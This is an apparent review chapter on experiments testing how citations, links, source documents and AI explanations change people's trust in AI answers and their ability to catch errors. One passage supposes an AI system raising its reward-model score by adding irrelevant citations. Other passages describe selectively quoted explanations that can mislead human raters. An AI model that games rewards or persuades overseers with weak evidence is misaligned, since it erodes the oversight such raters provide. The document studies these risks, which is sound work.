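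Citations help less with omission errors than with commission errors. A citation is attached to something the AI wrote, so it cannot lead the reader to something the AI left out. Suppose a patient mentions a drug allergy and the AI-written note does not include it. If every sentence in the note matches the recording, a doctor who checks each one will find nothing wrong. To notice the missing allergy, the doctor has to remember the conversation or go through the recording without using the note as a guide.

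## Experiments on how citations change trust

The gauges in the cockpit experiments were always on the screen, so nobody knows whether their presence made students trust the aid more. Researchers can test whether citations make people trust a chatbot more by comparing how much people believe the same answer with and without links.

### The same answers with and without links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran the largest test of this kind, with 4,927 people who roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. In early 2024 they entered nine queries into Google and saved the resulting AI Overviews. Five were policy questions, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime, and the other four covered inflation, jobs lost to AI, vaccines and climate change. They randomly assigned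 participants to six groups. One group of 814 people saw the answers with every link removed, and another of 785 saw the same text with clickable links. The other four groups tested features such as coloured highlighting.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the score for bias and averaged the five scores. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with an interested friend.

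Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12. Both effects are very small, about 7% of a standard deviation. They are also less certain than the main analysis suggests, because it treated nine ratings by one person as if they came from nine people. To check whether chance alone could explain the effects, Li and Aral reshuffled the group assignments 500 times. Effects this large appeared in about 3% of the reshuffles for trust and 4% for sharing. The effect on trust was clear for only three of the nine queries, and it was larger among people without a college degree.

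According to the paper's abstract, links increase trust even when they are "incorrect or hallucinated". The test behind this claim was mild. For seven of the queries, Li and Aral made a second version of the answer, changing one link and leaving any others intact. Five of the new links were broken, and two led to irrelevant pages. Each person in the group with links saw the altered version of three answers, chosen at random.

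The altered answers scored 0.02 points lower on trust, a difference indistinguishable from zero (95% interval about −0.05 to +0.01). A bad link could still cancel half the benefit of having links. The estimate for the two irrelevant pages alone is too imprecise to be very useful. Readers usually can't tell that a link is broken until they click it, so the result mostly confirms that few people clicked or cared. It doesn't show how people would treat an answer whose sources were all visibly wrong.

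### Answers to people's own questions

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations on any answer, some saw one on every answer and some saw five. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when the reader hovered over it. For 110 people, the addresses came from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer. For another 87, they came from searches for other participants' questions, so they were unrelated to the answer.

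Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. If readers were weighing citations as evidence, five should persuade them more than one, so they seem to be responding more to the presence of a source than to its content.

Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, and only 0.13 higher than no citations. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, but the ratings varied so widely that a 0.13-point difference could easily be due to chance.

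### Do people notice bad citations?

Random citations therefore seem to have reduced trust in the chatbot somewhat in this experiment, whereas a bad link made no clear difference in Li and Aral's. Three differences may explain this. Ding and colleagues replaced every citation rather than one link per answer. Their readers could see an unrelated address just by hovering over the citation. The readers had also written the questions themselves, which should make an unrelated address easier to recognise.

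Hovering cannot explain much of the gap, however, because participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%). For those answers to lower the overall average by 0.27 points, trust in each would have to fall by nearly three points on average. When people checked a random citation, their trust in the answer averaged 7.55, only about 0.3 points below the average for all answers with random citations. People who had come across a random citation also did not trust later answers any less.

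So most of the gap comes from answers whose addresses nobody looked at. The most likely explanation is that the 87 people with random citations happened to rate slightly more harshly than the 110 with relevant ones. Ding and colleagues also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes differences between people look like effects of the citations. The two experiments may not disagree, and neither gives good evidence that readers notice bad citations.

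### Doubt and checking

People checked few answers, but 42% of those who saw citations hovered over at least one during the experiment. The figure was 58% for people with five citations per answer and 25% for people with one, perhaps partly because the cursor is more likely to pass over one of five citations by accident.

People trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't. Ding and colleagues take this as support for Baier's view that trusting means not checking. But checking could also have lowered trust, if the address belonged to an unfamiliar or unsuitable website. Or a third factor could have caused both the checking and the lower trust. A strange answer might prompt people to check it and also deserve a low rating, and some people may be both more curious and more critical than others. Participants rated the answers after they'd had the chance to hover over the citations,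 so the order of events doesn't show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would have to choose at random which answers people checked.

The answer matters for design, because if checking leads to doubt, getting more people to look could lower their trust in correct answers too.

### Citations as a signal of credibility

Trusting a cited answer more without opening the source can be reasonable. Human authors know that anyone could look up their sources, so a citation is some evidence of care. Seymour and colleagues suggest that their participants, who were university students, carried this expectation over from academic papers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports another set of interviews, in which one participant said a link makes it seem "like they actually went in and did research", even though that person had previously received links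 to fake websites.

A citation's value as a signal depends on how it was added. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the software searched for sources after the chatbot had written its answer, so even the relevant ones didn't show where the answer came from. Commercial products often search first, but this does not guarantee good sources. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts objected to at least one source in over a third of the web-search answers they examined. Readers may not notice such differences. The 12 students in Ouyang and Narechania's study were mostly very satisfied with the chatbots' answers, even from systems with less accurate references.

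Showing sources does not always measurably raise trust. The paper with the interviews also reports an experiment in which 5,151 US adults each saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Small source icons below the answer did not significantly raise trust or perceived accuracy compared with no icons. But nobody could click the icons, and only about 500 people saw them without any other cue, which is too few to detect an effect as small as Li and Aral's. Participants were also poor at spotting errors, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. On a five-point accuracy scale, they rated correct answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63.

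Trust ratings may also miss changes in what people believe. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), how citations were displayed had little effect on how credible people found a chatbot, but people who saw the sources in a sidebar came to agree more with claims about the topic they were researching.

### What users vote for

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied users' choices between answers rather than their ratings. On the study's website, two unnamed AI systems with web search answered the same question side by side, and the user could vote for the better answer. The researchers collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks.

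Users tended to favour the answer with more citations. The estimated effect was 0.209, apparently in log-odds per standard deviation. If so, users would choose an answer with one standard deviation more citations over an otherwise equal answer about 55% of the time. Length had a larger estimated effect, 0.334. Ding and colleagues found no benefit from extra citations, but their participants never saw answers with different numbers of citations side by side.

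For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had an AI system compare each claim with the page it cited. Citations that supported the claim and those irrelevant to it had almost the same association with winning votes (0.29 and 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect either way.

This does not prove that irrelevant citations win votes, because an answer with more cited claims usually says more, and users may have liked the additional content. Some of the citations counted as irrelevant were also for claims that differed only subtly from the source. Users favoured answers that cited technical forums, blogs and social media, and were less keen on those that cited Wikipedia, possibly because its articles are long and can lag behind the news. They may have read the names of the sites without checking whether the pages supported the claims.

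Developers also train AI systems on preferences like these votes. They often build a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer, and then train the AI to score well on it. A reward model trained on these votes would probably give an irrelevant citation nearly as much credit as a supporting one. The AI could then raise its score by adding citations of any kind, and irrelevant ones are easier to find. Readers would see more citations, but each would be weaker evidence that the answer was right. Zhu and colleagues found a related problem with written justifications, which became less useful for catching errors after training on preferred answers.

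Miroyan and colleagues did not train a model to test this prediction. As a remedy, they suggest combining human preferences with objective measures, such as whether each source supports its claim. When they compared a model with and without web search in a general chat setting, they turned off its citations to avoid biasing the votes.

### When more trust does harm

The extra trust that citations produce does harm only when the answer is wrong, so it doesn't by itself show that citations make oversight worse. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and citations make readers two percentage points more likely to accept any answer. Readers then accept 18 more correct answers and two more wrong ones. They catch a smaller share of the wrong answers, but they are worse off overall only if accepting a wrong answer harms them more than nine times as much as accepting a right one helps them.

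To find out whether citations make people accept more errors, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Ding and colleagues did not grade their chatbot's answers, and the Search Arena votes record only what users liked. Li and Aral found errors in two of their nine answers. The one on fighting inflation recommended higher government spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. This was one of the three queries where links clearly raised trust. The other faulty answer, on vaccines, gave a much narrower age range for a booster than its source did, and links had no clear effect on trust in it. The study was not designed to test whether links make errors more credible, and one result out of nine could be due to chance, but the inflation answer shows how a link might do so even when readers could find the error by checking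 the source.

Another worry is that reassured readers will stop paying attention. Li and Aral found that people spent about one second less on a page for each extra point of trust. But links raised trust by only 0.09 points, which would correspond to a tenth of a second less, and people who had links spent six seconds longer per page than people without them. They also made about one extra click for every three answers. Most of the extra time came in the first three answers, and they may have spent some of it reading the links rather than checking the claims. A bad link in the first answer, where people looked hardest, did not clearly lower their trust in that answer.

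Evidence can also move trust in the right direction if people take it in. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) showed ten claims about visitors to an online shop to 90 people whose work involved data analysis. Four of the claims were wrong. One group saw only the claims, and a second also saw the computer code behind them and its output. A third saw a panel that laid out the steps of the analysis in charts and plain words. Participants rated each claim from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

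| Evidence beside the claim | Average rating of correct claims | Average rating of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Panel showing the analysis | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without evidence, people found the wrong claims slightly more believable than the correct ones. The evidence panel reversed this, but it is an unfair test of evidence because the software marked each wrong claim and the mismatch in red, so participants could answer correctly by relying on the colour alone.

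The code had no such marking, and just over half the people who saw it had little or no programming experience. Even so, seeing the code raised participants' belief in correct claims and lowered their belief in wrong ones. On average they were undecided about the wrong claims, so many would presumably have let an error through. They also saw the code from the start and were told to judge each claim "based on the above information", whereas readers of a cited answer first have to decide to open the source.

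## Experiments on links and on documents in the same window

Two experiments with AI-written text recorded who opened the evidence and who then rejected a wrong answer. The evidence was on outside web pages in one experiment and one click away in the same window as the AI's verdict in the other.

### Links to outside pages

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether a cockroach or a moon jellyfish went into space first. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question, and participants then chose an answer themselves. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and had made half of them wrong. Participants could open Theta's links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web. They warned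 participants that Theta could be inaccurate, but did not say how often, and never told them whether an answer was right.

Some answers were a single sentence, and others came with an explanation, a paragraph of supporting detail. Half of all the answers had three web addresses underneath. Everyone saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

| Shown with the answer | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong | Opened a link when the AI was wrong |
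|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | – |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | – |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 27.9% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 22.1% |

The middle column of results gives the detection rate, because with only two possible answers, anyone who rejected a wrong answer was correct. Links alone raised the rate by 10 percentage points (95% interval roughly 3 to 17, if each response is treated as independent). Adding links to an explanation raised it by 6 points, which could be due to chance. People with links also accepted slightly more of the right answers, so they had not simply become more suspicious of every answer.

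The detection rates are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, which is worse than chance. When Theta gave only a one-sentence answer, participants accepted 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones, presumably because the wrong ones sounded more plausible. The differences between the rows are therefore more useful than the rates themselves, which probably don't apply to everyday chatbot errors.

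Links improved people's judgment but also made them more confident, including many who were wrong. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, participants' average confidence in their own answers was 4.92 out of 7 without links and 5.43 with them, although more than two-thirds of those with links still answered incorrectly.

### Who caught the errors

The formula from the theory section, v × d + (1 − v) × b, shows where the extra catches came from. Across all the wrong answers with links, people opened at least one link 25% of the time. They caught the error 37% of the time when they had opened a link and 24.2% of the time when they had not:

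0.25 × 37% + 0.75 × 24.2% = 27.4%

Links raised the detection rate by about eight points, from 19.5%, but people who opened one still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. People who had links and ignored them also did almost five points better than people who had no links.

If everyone would have caught 19.5% of the errors without links, then people who opened links account for 4.4 points of the gain, and people who didn't account for 3.5. But Kim and colleagues randomly assigned only whether links appeared. Participants chose whether to open them, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't. Suppose the people who opened links were more careful and would have caught 30% of the errors anyway, while the rest would have caught 16%, which still averages 19.5%. Opening a link would then have added only seven points to their rate, and most of the total gain would have come from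 people who opened nothing. If people instead opened links when they knew least about the subject, opening them accounts for more than 4.4 points of the gain. The experiment can't show which of these happened.

A few people did most of the checking. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Those 45 accounted for 57% of the cases in which someone opened a link. Participants were no more likely to open links when Theta was wrong (25.0%) than when it was right (26.6%). These results resemble Yazan and colleagues' finding that whether people check depends more on the person than on the answer.

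It is less clear why unopened links would help. Kim and colleagues suggest that links may encourage slower, more careful thinking. But people who had links and did not open them spent about four seconds longer on a question than people without links (an average of 1.08 minutes, compared with 1.02). Warren and colleagues suspect that the credibility of the linked websites was part of the reason. Yet Kim and colleagues attached links to right and wrong answers equally often, so a link to a reputable website did not indicate that the answer was right.

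Some of the link addresses contained evidence. For example, Theta wrongly answered that the human eye does not have more than a million moving parts, and the address of a link below that answer included the words "over 2 million working parts". A reader could have noticed the contradiction without clicking, much as Punwasi saw the headline about Hulk Hogan's death. But few of the addresses were so revealing, and differences between people could also explain the gap.

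### Why opening a link often failed

The links were real and relevant, but the linked pages often did not contain what the reader needed. When Theta wrongly claimed that the moon had received more human visitors than the deepest part of the Mariana Trench, two of its three links led to pages about people who had walked on the moon, and the third led to a magazine article about what explorers had found in the trench. The correct version of the answer linked to a list of people who had reached the bottom. Fok and Weld raised this problem about comparisons, where a reader needs evidence about both sides.

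This probably happened because the researchers collected links for a wrong answer by asking Perplexity why that answer was correct. A chatbot that generates an answer first and then searches for support could produce a similarly one-sided list. One participant complained that none of the sources for an answer about gorillas mentioned gorillas.

Some people also missed errors that were visible in the explanations themselves. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. One of Theta's explanations put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People rejected the self-contradicting answers 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. They still accepted the self-contradicting answers about 70% of the time, even though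 the text in front of them showed that these could not be right. Many of them must have looked at the evidence without using it, like the students who opened every reading in the life-support experiments.

Participants who opened links spent about a minute longer on the question and were correct about 11 percentage points more often, across Theta's right and wrong answers combined. If opening the links caused the whole improvement, they gained one extra correct answer for about every nine minutes of checking. Participants received a flat $3.75, so they had little financial reason to spend that time.

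Opening links does not seem to have made people distrust correct answers. When Theta was right, people accepted its answer 81.7% of the time if they had opened a link and 74.8% if they had not. This is reassuring because in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people trusted the answers they checked less than the others. Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well Theta had justified its answers. Those who opened links rated wrong answers 0.8 points lower and right answers 0.25 points lower than those who did not. They may have read something that lowered their opinion of the wrong answers, or they may have opened links because they already had good reason to doubt those answers.

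### Documents one click away

Warren and colleagues put the evidence much closer to the AI's output, in two boxes on the same screen that each opened to show a document. Their 208 participants assessed eight claims, for example that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. An AI fact-checker judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. It was right about four of the eight.

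Each of these documents consisted of one or several sentences from an outside source, according to the instructions reproduced in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers. The researchers hid the names of the sources and asked participants to assume that they were reasonably reliable. Because the documents were short, opening a box took a few seconds and usually led straight to the relevant passage, whereas participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues had to look for that passage on a web page that might not contain it.

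Warren and colleagues found that 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened no documents. People used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. They distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones much better than the participants who had links and explanations from Theta, who accepted 79.9% of its right answers and 76.9% of its wrong ones.

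The study cannot show that the documents reduced overreliance, because every participant had access to them. Measuring their effect would have required a group who saw the same claims and verdicts without any documents. Law and colleagues did include a group without evidence, so they could tell that their panel showing the steps of the analysis had changed people's ratings.

The available choices also differed. Participants in the study by Warren and colleagues could use the AI's verdict or choose to "do more research", which they did not then have to do. Anyone who was unsure could safely choose more research without deciding that the AI was wrong, and participants did so for more than a quarter of the correct verdicts. Participants who doubted Theta's answer could reject it only by choosing the opposite one, so some probably accepted answers they would have preferred to investigate.

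People also relied on the AI's certainty percentage, even with two relevant documents within reach. The percentage could not help them, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. People used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

Sun reports that people followed the AI in 50% of the decisions where they said they had used the documents and in 64% of those where they said they had not. This fits with documents helping people resist bad advice, but the figures combine the AI's right and wrong verdicts, so people who used the documents may have rejected more of both. They may also have turned to the documents because they already doubted the AI. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

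### Why the opening rates differ

Most participants opened every box in one experiment, while most opened none of the links in the other. An obvious explanation is that a box on the same screen takes less effort to open than a link to an unfamiliar page. The few sentences in the box were also probably more likely than the linked page to expose an error.

The tasks also gave people different reasons to look at the evidence. Kim and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they had a question and had received a response from an AI. Warren and colleagues told participants to imagine that their job was to release assessments of claims, and asked whether they could rely on the AI's verdict, so their role was to oversee the AI from the start. These participants also practised on an example that pointed out the evidence boxes. After every claim, they had to say which information they had used,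 with "evidence" as one of the options, so from the second claim on they knew they would be asked.

Warren and colleagues say the stakes may have seemed higher in a fact-checking task. But in an earlier experiment they cite, people clicked links only about 7% of the time even when the questions were about health, so high stakes alone are evidently not enough to make people click.

The researchers set a five-minute limit on each claim, partly to draw attention back to the AI. The limit may have raised the opening rate, because the documents disappeared when time ran out, which gave participants who might otherwise have put off looking a reason to open them promptly. It may instead have kept the rate from being even higher, though five minutes is plenty of time to read a few sentences.

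Because the experiments differed in all these ways at once, they can't show how much of the gap came from distance. Moving documents into the same window should make people open them more often, but there is no reason to expect 64% of ordinary users to open all of them.

### Being watched

Before their online experiment, Kim and colleagues watched over video calls as 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and thought aloud. These people checked the sources in 30 of the 47 cases (63.8%) where ChatGPT supplied any. In the online experiment, where nobody was watching, the rate was 25.8%.

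Having to describe what they are doing to a researcher may make people check more, either because they want to appear careful or because talking slows them down. The researchers cite earlier work showing that thinking aloud can change behaviour. If observation accounts for even half of the gap, a company that watches a few people try its product could badly overestimate how often customers will check.

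The 38-point gap is probably larger than the effect of being watched, because there were other differences too. ChatGPT often gave no sources unless someone asked for them, and a person who has just asked for a source is likely to open it. In the second half of each session, the researchers also showed participants a list of possible follow-up requests, including one for supporting sources. Participants received sources in 30 of 47 tasks in that half, up from 17 of 48 in the first. They had also volunteered for an hour-long study, and some described themselves as experts on AI.

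People who checked sources in these sessions also caught more errors. In seven of the 11 cases where someone checked the sources for a wrong answer, they ended up with the right one. For example, ChatGPT got the size of a Go board wrong in a question about placing grains of rice on it, doubling the number on each square. A participant who had first accepted its answer noticed the mistake after checking the sources. Seven out of 11 is well above the 37% in the online experiment, but the numbers are tiny, the questions were different, and people could ask ChatGPT to try again.

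This matters for overseers because they do much of their work unobserved. A doctor who checks every line of an AI-written note while a researcher is in the room may check far fewer lines at the end of a normal shift.

### When an explanation takes the place of evidence

A fluent explanation can make people feel that they have seen the evidence. The clearest sign of this comes from Warren and colleagues, who randomly assigned participants to different kinds of explanation. Among people who saw only the AI's verdict and certainty, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who also saw an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance or, given the random assignment, to differences between the people in each group.

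However, those who opened fewer documents did not clearly accept more errors. Participants accepted 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when they had an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when they had an explanation of the uncertainty, and 35.5% when they had neither. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. Compared with no explanation, an explanation of the verdict could have changed this rate by anywhere from a drop of about four percentage points to a rise of 12.

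The explanations may have done little harm because they quoted the documents. For a claim that windmills never generate as much energy as it takes to build them, the explanation quoted a passage saying that a windmill on a good site could generate that much within three years. A reader who saw the quotation had less need to open the document. The researchers had also checked and lightly edited every explanation. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation with selective or misleading quotations could be very persuasive, and a reader who didn't open the document couldn't tell what the AI had left out.

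In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened links slightly less often when there was an explanation, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086). Explanations had a clearer effect on error detection, lowering the rate from 31.8% to 23.1% among people who had links.

The drop in link opening can explain very little of that fall. When Theta was wrong, an explanation reduced the opening rate by 5.8 points. If each opening adds 12.8 points to the chance of catching an error, that reduction accounts for only about 0.7 points of the 8.7-point fall. The rest most likely happened because the explanations convinced people, including some who opened the links. Encouraging people to click may therefore not be enough if they have already read a convincing case for the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting the sources or placing them above the explanation, but did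 not test either layout.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme case, in which an explanation replaced the evidence. They asked 162 people to check details, such as where a study took place, that an AI had extracted from news articles about threatened animals. About 30% were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third only an AI-written explanation.

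The published averages for accuracy and acceptance make it possible to estimate what each group would do with 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong:

| Material available | Wrong answers caught (of 30) | Right answers rejected (of 70) | Average time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 22 | 6 | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 24 | 11 | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 12 | 1 | 25 seconds |

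People with only an explanation caught about half as many errors as the others. But they rejected almost no right answers, so their accuracy (80.8%) was not significantly lower than that of people with the article (85.7%) or the paragraphs (83.1%). A researcher who measured only accuracy could easily have missed the difference. Explanations were most harmful when the answer was a list or a summary, such as a study's main finding, rather than a single fact. People with the paragraphs tended to reject too many of these answers, possibly because three paragraphs did not always cover the whole answer.

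Irons and colleagues made the explanations unusually easy to trust by telling participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. They also left out responses from people who had not opened enough of the material, so the results show how well people judge after looking, not how many would look. Nobody had both an explanation and the article, so the experiment shows what people lose when they have only an explanation, not that an explanation distracts them from an article beside it.

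One remedy is to show the evidence without the explanation, as in designs that give paid raters evidence without a verdict. But this could lead people to reject more right answers. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants accepted 73.4% of right answers with links alone and 79.9% with links and an explanation. If an AI is right less than about 57% of the time, people who behave like these participants will give more correct answers without the explanation. If it is right 91% of the time, then for every 1,000 answers, removing the explanation would lead them to catch about eight more errors and reject about 59 more right answers. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

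## Experiments giving human raters evidence, reasoning or verdicts

AI companies pay people to judge what their models write, and use the ratings to train and evaluate those models. Checking is these raters' whole job, but mistakes get harder to spot as models answer harder questions, so researchers have tried giving raters AI assistants. An assistant can show a rater the sources it found, its reasoning, its verdict, or all three. A rater who sees all three may simply copy the verdict.

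Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the effect of each part in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to users, and asked crowd workers (people who do short paid tasks online) whether each sentence was accurate. The workers could search the web. The researchers used the majority view of three raters trained in fact-checking as the answer key.

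The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out verbatim quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, threw out badly formatted runs, and took the majority verdict of the rest, which was right for 87.7% of the sentences. Individual crowd workers without help were right 75.1% of the time.

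### Sending the doubtful cases to people

People who are less accurate than an AI overall can still improve its results if they do better on the cases that are hard for it. To find these cases, Jain and colleagues measured the AI's confidence by the share of its runs that agreed with the majority verdict. If more than 62% agreed, they kept the AI's verdict. Otherwise they replaced it with the majority vote of several human raters.

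This sent 280 sentences, 15% of the total, to people. The AI was right about roughly 169 of them and the majority vote of unaided raters about 200, which raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

Routing can improve accuracy only so far, because nobody checks the sentences the AI is confident about. Those sentences contained about 125 of the AI's about 236 errors, so even perfect human raters would have brought overall accuracy to only 93.5%. The method also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. That was true of this fact-checker, but if an AI made most of its mistakes confidently, human raters would not see most of them.

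### What to show the raters

Jain and colleagues then gave the sentences with low AI confidence to ten separate groups of crowd workers, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. All the groups could search the web, and the researchers warned those who saw the fact-checker's output that it could be misleading.

The best results came from evidence-only assistance, in this case the search results and selected quotations. Accuracy on the 280 sentences was 73.3% with this help. For the unaided group, Jain and colleagues give 69.3% in one place and 67.3% in several others. The lower figure fits their breakdown by whether the AI was right:

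| Shown to raters | Raters correct when the AI was right | Raters correct when the AI was wrong | Raters correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5% on these sentences.)

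Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict were about 15 percentage points more accurate on sentences the AI had got right and about 16 points less accurate on those it had got wrong. The AI was right slightly more often than not, so overall accuracy rose by only two or three points, which could be due to chance. Results were similar when raters also saw the AI's confidence score: they were 84% correct when the AI was right, and did significantly worse than with no help when it was wrong. These raters had the same quotations as the evidence-only group, but wrong verdicts still misled them.

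Showing raters only the quotations helped them when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI may have found useful sources even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them, so raters who saw only the quotations could still draw the right one. However, the AI selected the quotations, so raters still relied on its judgment of what was relevant.

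Whether to show raters the AI's verdict depends on how often it is right. Raters scored about 7 points higher with the full output than with quotations alone when the AI was right, and about 19 points lower when it was wrong, so adding the reasoning and verdict helps overall only if the AI is right at least 74% of the time. The AI met that threshold on the whole set, but it was right on only 60.5% of the sentences that routing gives to people. A company that chooses its rater assistant by testing it on ordinary cases could therefore pick the wrong design for difficult ones.

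The other kinds of help did little. Accuracy was 68.7% when raters saw search results without selected quotations. It was 64.9%, slightly lower than with no help, when they saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Raters shown both outputs had twice as much text to read as anyone else and may have ignored it.

The benefit of showing raters only the evidence is less certain than the harm from showing them a wrong verdict. The improvement over no help had a p-value of 0.023, but this was one of nine comparisons with the same unaided group. Even if there were no real difference in any of the nine, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be up to about one in five. Raters shown only the evidence were also not significantly more accurate overall than those shown the full output. The fall in accuracy when raters saw a wrong verdict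 with its reasoning was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

### Time and money

Every kind of help made raters slower in this experiment, and search results alone slowed them most, although in the calculation of when checking is worthwhile, moving evidence closer makes a check easier. The researchers had told everyone to value quality over quantity, and raters apparently read what they received in addition to doing their own research. An employer who wants the extra accuracy would have to pay for that time.

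Jain and colleagues also offered some groups double pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. With this offer, unaided raters correctly rated 67.1% of the sentences the AI had got wrong, up from 61.4%, but overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. In the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, a larger reward did reduce overreliance, possibly because anyone who traced the path in a maze was sure to find the error, whereas a rater could spend much longer on a sentence and still not know whether the AI was right.

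### When the raters had more practice

Jain and colleagues ran another round with 264 raters to get enough ratings per sentence to measure how much evidence-only assistance adds to routing. These raters' majority vote was right for 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. Errors fell from about 236 with the AI alone to 205 with unaided raters and 167 with evidence-aided raters.

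Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice, as well as the evidence, could have contributed to the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. The unaided ratings came from the first round, while the new round was open to people who had taken part in earlier ones.

A later round suggests that it did. Jain and colleagues ran four new groups at the same time, averaging 471 raters each, from the same pool, which was now more experienced. Unaided raters were right about 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Accuracy on the whole set was 90.3% when their majority votes were used for the low-confidence sentences and 90.5% when evidence-aided raters' votes were used, so the benefit of the evidence had almost disappeared. Raters who saw the full output, including the verdict and confidence score, were right about 70.0% of the 280 sentences, significantly worse than raters without help.

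The harm arose because the AI's verdict was right for only 60.5% of these sentences, so a rater who is right 74% of the time usually does worse by moving closer to it. It is less clear why the quotations stopped helping. Practised raters may have learned to find equally good sources themselves, since they could always search the web. The raters who kept coming back may also have been better from the start. In that case, the higher scores partly reflect who took part, and the experiment shows that evidence helps weaker raters more, but not that raters stop benefiting from it with practice.

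A company can't test an assistant once and assume it will keep working. A design that helps new raters may do nothing for them a few months later, and if it includes a verdict, it may start to make them worse. A design that doesn't help at first could also become useful if the AI improves faster than the raters do.

### Passages and explanations

Earlier experiments found that people resist errors better when they see sources than when they see an AI's explanation of those sources. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 crowd workers 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs, both, or a pair of explanations, one arguing for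 the claim and one against it.

Passages and explanations raised accuracy about equally, from 59% with only the claim to 73% and 74%. People with an explanation needed one minute per claim, while people with passages needed two and a half. On these figures, explanations look like the better choice. But ChatGPT's explanation reached the wrong conclusion for 22% of the claims, and splitting the results shows what happened then:

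| Shown with the claim | People correct when the explanation was right | People correct when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

As in the DeepMind experiment, the averages were similar despite large gains and losses. People given a wrong explanation did worse than people given no information. Those who caught the error had most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For instance, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave those same places for his death and burial. An AI that contradicts itself less often would give readers fewer chances to notice its errors.

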